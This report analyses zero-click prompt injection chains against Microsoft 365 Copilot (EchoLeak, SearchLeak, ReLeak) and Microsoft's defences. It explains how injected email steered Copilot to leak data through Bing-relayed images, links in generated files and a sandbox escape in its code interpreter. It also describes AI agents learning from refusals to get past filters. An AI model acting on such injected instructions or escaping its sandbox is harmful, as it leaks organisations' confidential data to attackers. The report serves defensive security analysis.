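In the first chain, Copilot writes confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and Bing passes the request on to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak, by comparison, needed at least one click.

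The second chain uses Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot creates a file containing a link with the stolen data in its address, and saves it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers follow the link when they process the new file in the background. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, although nobody had opened the file.

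This channel bypasses the browser, so neither link removal nor the Content Security Policy helps against it. Closing Copilot would not have stopped the transfer either.

The third chain uses the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment supposed to be cut off from everything else. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves it. Cato's researchers broke this isolation and had a program send the data straight to an outside server. Pixel Magazine considers this case the most embarrassing for Microsoft because it contradicts the documentation.

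A customer who relied on that guarantee would have had no reason to think the code interpreter could send data out. The interpreter is also available to assistants that companies build with Copilot Studio or a similar tool, Agent Builder, but Antipov writes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those assistants.

Microsoft rated the code flaw critical. Its CVSS score rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6, according to Antipov. Under the CVSS formula, an attack that leaks data across a security boundary scores 7.4 if the victim must do something and 8.6 if not. The revision may therefore reflect the same difficulty as with EchoLeak, which was deciding whether the employee's question to Copilot counts as user interaction. Two of the three identifiers were still marked "reserved" when Cato published, so their full public records had not yet appeared.

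Cato's researchers directed AI agents that helped them look for weaknesses by writing test cases, analysing why Copilot had refused and adjusting the next attempt. In 2024, Zenity Labs already considered blocked injections quick to replace. Automated testing would probably make replacing them even easier, for attackers as well as for researchers and Microsoft.

Microsoft fixed these flaws faster than EchoLeak, which took about four months from the report to the completed repair. It closed the code channel within four to seven weeks, depending on when in the reporting period Cato reported it, and the other two within about twelve to sixteen weeks. Faisal writes that Microsoft made the repairs on its servers and that customers had to do nothing, although Pixel Magazine tells readers that they are safe if they keep Microsoft 365 up to date. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

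Faisal quotes the researchers' judgement that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The evidence supports the conclusion on the entry point, because an email from a stranger could still control Copilot. The conclusion is less fair to the work on outgoing channels, since two of the three relied on creating files and running code, abilities that Copilot did not use in the EchoLeak chain.

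### The repeated use of Bing

Researchers already knew about the remaining channel, Bing. Bargury had used Bing searches in 2024 to leak data a few bits at a time. Ravia's list of allowed domains in the EchoLeak report also included Bing, though Aim sent its data through Teams instead. When Varonis examined Copilot's search page for SearchLeak, Bing was still an allowed domain, and one of Bing's features would fetch any address.

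Microsoft had mitigated SearchLeak by the time Varonis published it in June 2026, yet Cato reported another relay through Bing six to ten weeks later. Microsoft may have repaired another part of the SearchLeak chain, such as the late wrapper, and left the image search unchanged. Or it may have repaired the image search, in which case Cato found a different way to make Bing fetch an address. Antipov describes the two channels as similar but does not say whether they used the same feature.

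Either way, the problem was foreseeable. In its June report, Varonis had advised security teams to review their lists of allowed domains and to treat any domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a potential way out for data. Microsoft closed the Bing channel in ReLeak on 15 November, five months later.

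## Microsoft's defences and the limits of testing before release

In July 2025, the month after EchoLeak became public, the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) described how Microsoft defends its AI products against indirect prompt injection. Microsoft called the technique an "inherent risk" of modern language models and one of the most common in the AI vulnerability reports it receives. The company tries to design products so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every injection. It compares this to the protections in ordinary software that keep attackers from exploiting memory flaws.

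Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work but will miss some attempts, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. It prefers deterministic defences, but says that detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem.

### Defences that lower the odds

Microsoft writes system prompts that tell the model to be wary of outside text. It has also developed Spotlighting, which changes the outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's question. The simplest version puts a random marker before and after an email. Another inserts a special character between words, and a third rewrites the email in an encoding that a model can read but looks nothing like ordinary text. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything marked this way.

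An outsider could type the fixed labels that Zenity Labs found in Copilot's context in 2024, but could not guess a random marker. Spotlighting also gives the model some record of which text came from outside, which EchoLeak showed was needed. However, the model may fail to use that record correctly, and nothing outside the model enforces its use.

Microsoft also offers developers a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injections in several languages and updates as new ones appear. Classifiers of this kind are best at detecting attacks similar to past ones, and EchoLeak's email got past Copilot's classifier because it was worded like office mail. A research tool called TaskTracker examines the model's internal activity instead of its input text. It might detect an email that never mentions AI but still diverts the model from the employee's request. Microsoft lists TaskTracker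 as research, not as a working part of Copilot.

### Defences that forbid an outcome

An injected email cannot leak a file that never enters Copilot's context. Companies can therefore label sensitive files and set policies that stop Copilot from summarising them. This protects only labelled files, and as Bargury pointed out in 2024, companies do not label everything.

Microsoft also blocks known ways of sending data out. It blocked images after Rehberger reported that they could be used this way, and later blocked certain links. Microsoft writes that it looks for variants of each reported flaw and protects against the general class, but its record with Copilot is uneven. The link filter missed the reference-style links in EchoLeak, and three months after MSRC's article, Logue published an attack that used links inside diagrams. Both were variants of a route that Microsoft already blocked.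 A filter is guaranteed to stop only the attack that its programmers had in mind, so one written for a particular link format doesn't stop attacks that use another.

A guarantee can also fail because the software enforcing it has a flaw, as Cato showed by sending data out of Copilot's code sandbox.

Where Microsoft cannot rule out harm in these ways, it asks the user to approve the action. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that such steps make a product less convenient.

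A more ambitious approach tracks where data came from. Microsoft's researchers built a system called FIDES on information-flow control, an established computer security technique. FIDES labels each piece of data with its origin and passes the label on to anything derived from it. Rules enforced outside the model limit what can be done with labelled data. In the EchoLeak example, the stranger's email would be labelled "untrusted", and so would the answer that Copilot wrote after reading it. A rule could then stop the browser from loading any outside image in that answer. The model might still follow the email's instructions, but the contract would stay inside the company.

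The same rule would apply when an employee asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with a contract, so some legitimate answers would lose their images or links. In 2025 Microsoft presented FIDES as research it meant to build future defences on.

### Which defences would have closed the ReLeak channels

An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, is exposed to malicious text, and has a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but Copilot needs private data to be of any use, and it would be much less helpful if it ignored all mail from customers and suppliers. That leaves blocking the ways to send data out, which is what most of Microsoft's known fixes do. The trifecta does not cover attacks with aims other than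 data theft, such as Bargury's false bank details or Måløy's corrupted Word reports.

Reddy and Gujral propose measures against all three conditions. One, which they call provenance gating, would have Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the employee asks for it. They also propose tagging outside text, restricting what an answer may contain, tightening the Content Security Policy and asking the employee before Copilot contacts an outside address.

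They include a table of which measures stop which steps of an attack like EchoLeak. Its entries are predictions, since they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They nevertheless refer to "our tests" when explaining it. The table also lists provenance gating as failing to stop the final zero-click leak, which conflicts with their argument that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' email to answer questions about internal projects. That argument is more convincing than the table, since the model cannot follow instructions it never receives.

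The table below applies the main measures to ReLeak. Its entries are inferences from how each channel worked, not test results.

| Defence | Image that Bing relays | Link in a created file | Code that Copilot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use outside email only on request | Closes it | Closes it | Closes it |
| Mark outside text or filter it with a classifier | Lowers the odds | Lowers the odds | Lowers the odds |
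| CSP that allows no relaying domains | Closes it | No effect | No effect |
| Track where data came from | If the rules cover images | If the rules cover files | If the rules cover code |

Letting Copilot use outside email only on request is the one measure that closes all three channels at once. However, it doesn't protect an employee who asks for a summary of this morning's email, because that request also covers the attacker's message.

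Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter Content Security Policy that allows only those of the company's own domains that the application needs. Such a policy could still have allowed the relays through Bing and Teams, because both are Microsoft domains.

Asking the employee for approval would have helped only to a limited extent. With the Bing image, the employee would have seen a request to contact Bing, which looks harmless. With the created file, Microsoft's servers followed the link only after the chat had ended, when nobody was there to ask. Copilot could have asked before it created the file, but the employee would then have had to inspect the links inside it.

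### What Microsoft's AI Red Team expects from testing

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025), the team writes that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. It aims to make attacks cost more than attackers would gain from them, and recommends repeatedly attacking and repairing a product to achieve this. On prompt injection, the team advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may write anything, including any private information it has received.

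EchoLeak, which Aim reported to Microsoft that same month, closely fits this warning. One of the team's case studies also involved server-side request forgery in a video-processing application, and SearchLeak later used the same class of flaw to send data out through Bing. Microsoft's testers knew about both types of weakness, but there is no public account of whether they had tested them together on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team's case studies do not include that product, and MSRC's 2025 article describes defences without reporting how well they worked in Copilot before release.

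Microsoft's guidance likewise advises organisations that build AI systems to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce Copilot behaviour that people had reported earlier. This is evidence that fixes work against known attacks, but it gives little indication of whether they will stop new variants.

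### Paying outsiders to look

Microsoft also offers outside researchers $250 to $30,000 per flaw report through its *Copilot Bounty Program*, but the program covers the consumer product, and researchers must test with a personal account.

Microsoft ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, with the same range of awards. Only participants in Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event, could earn them. Microsoft offered at most $8,000 for a critical information disclosure, the category closest to most of the thefts described here, compared with $12,000 for the consumer product. A researcher whose attack chain also fitted a better-paid category, such as server-side request forgery, could have received up to $20,000.

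Researchers may still be paid for such a report even though that programme has ended. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*, Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, including those that no earlier programme covered. Under the terms of the two Copilot programmes, however, reports typically earn nothing if they concern a category of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Indirect prompt injection could fall under that description, although Microsoft does not say that it applies the exclusion in this way.

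eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* counts 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers across all of Microsoft's products between July 2025 and June 2026. The payouts averaged about $7,900 per report.

### Why testing before release did not prevent these attacks

Copilot gained abilities after its release that testing at launch could not have covered. Faisal writes that each new ability, such as creating files or running code, became a new way for data to leave. Microsoft could still test each ability when adding it, and Reddy and Gujral recommend treating every new feature as a new target for attack. Later additions also do not explain the attacks of 2024, which relied on basic functions such as reading email and citing sources.

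The chains also crossed several products. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Teams service that fetched outside addresses. Someone testing either product alone might have missed the problem, because Copilot's request went to an approved Microsoft domain and the Teams service appeared to be working normally. Varonis's SearchLeak chain also combined flaws in Copilot and Bing. Matsuoka, writing about hidden backdoors in AI agents, argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different system. The same applies to Copilot, because its risk depends heavily on the system around the model.

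This makes the flaws harder to find, but Aim, working from outside Microsoft, found the route through Teams. Microsoft had access to its own code and could have assigned people from several product teams to the same test.

Attackers can also change their wording until a filter lets it through. If a filter stops 99% of injected emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, the chance exceeds 99%. If the filter missed only one email in 1,000, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance.

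The 99% figure is an assumption, not a measurement of Copilot's classifier, and real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one email will probably stop a hundred copies of it, but an attacker who learns from each refusal, as Cato's AI agents did, may need far fewer attempts than the formula predicts. An attacker with a Copilot licence could also experiment on their own account and send the victim only the email that worked.

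A release test that runs a fixed set of known injections shows little about how well a system would resist a persistent attacker. Microsoft came closer to real conditions with LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which more than 800 people could adapt their attacks as they tried to get past prompt injection defences, although passing a filter is only one step of an attack. Microsoft released the dataset of more than 370,000 prompts for other researchers.

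The most convincing explanation for the entry point is that Microsoft already knew about the weakness and had no complete remedy. Rehberger had reported a related leak in Bing Chat in 2023 and a full attack chain against Copilot in early 2024. By the time Aim reported EchoLeak, more testing would only have confirmed again that an email could steer the product. Microsoft had to decide whether to sell an assistant that reads both strangers' email and company files while the problem remained unsolved.

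By contrast, Microsoft could fix many of the outgoing channels with ordinary engineering once somebody had found them. It did not need any advance in AI to recognise a second link format, or to check which domains on Copilot's list will fetch an address supplied by a stranger. Earlier testing could have made the most difference with these channels.

### The case in Microsoft's favour

The public record consists almost entirely of attacks that worked. If Microsoft's testers stopped similar attack chains before release, nobody outside the company would know. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of the flaws the testers missed, or conclude from a handful of published chains that the testing was poor. Outside researchers also have an advantage over pre-release testers, because they can keep looking for flaws for years after the product goes on sale.

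Many of the researchers who found these flaws also sell security products, so their broader conclusions should be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, since Microsoft issued fixes for them.

Private reporting also gave Microsoft time to fix EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three ReLeak chains before the researchers published them. There are no known attacks on customers through any of these flaws, and Faisal puts the immediate risk from the ReLeak flaws at close to zero now that the fixes are in place. Måløy's Word attack, however, still worked when he published it.

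Finding and fixing flaws after release has worked so far, judged by known harm to customers. But it depends on someone who will report a flaw finding it before a criminal does. AI is speeding up that search, and according to eSecurity Planet it drove a sharp rise in reports to Microsoft in the second half of the bounty year. Criminals can also use AI to look for the same flaws, and can exploit any they find before Microsoft fixes them.
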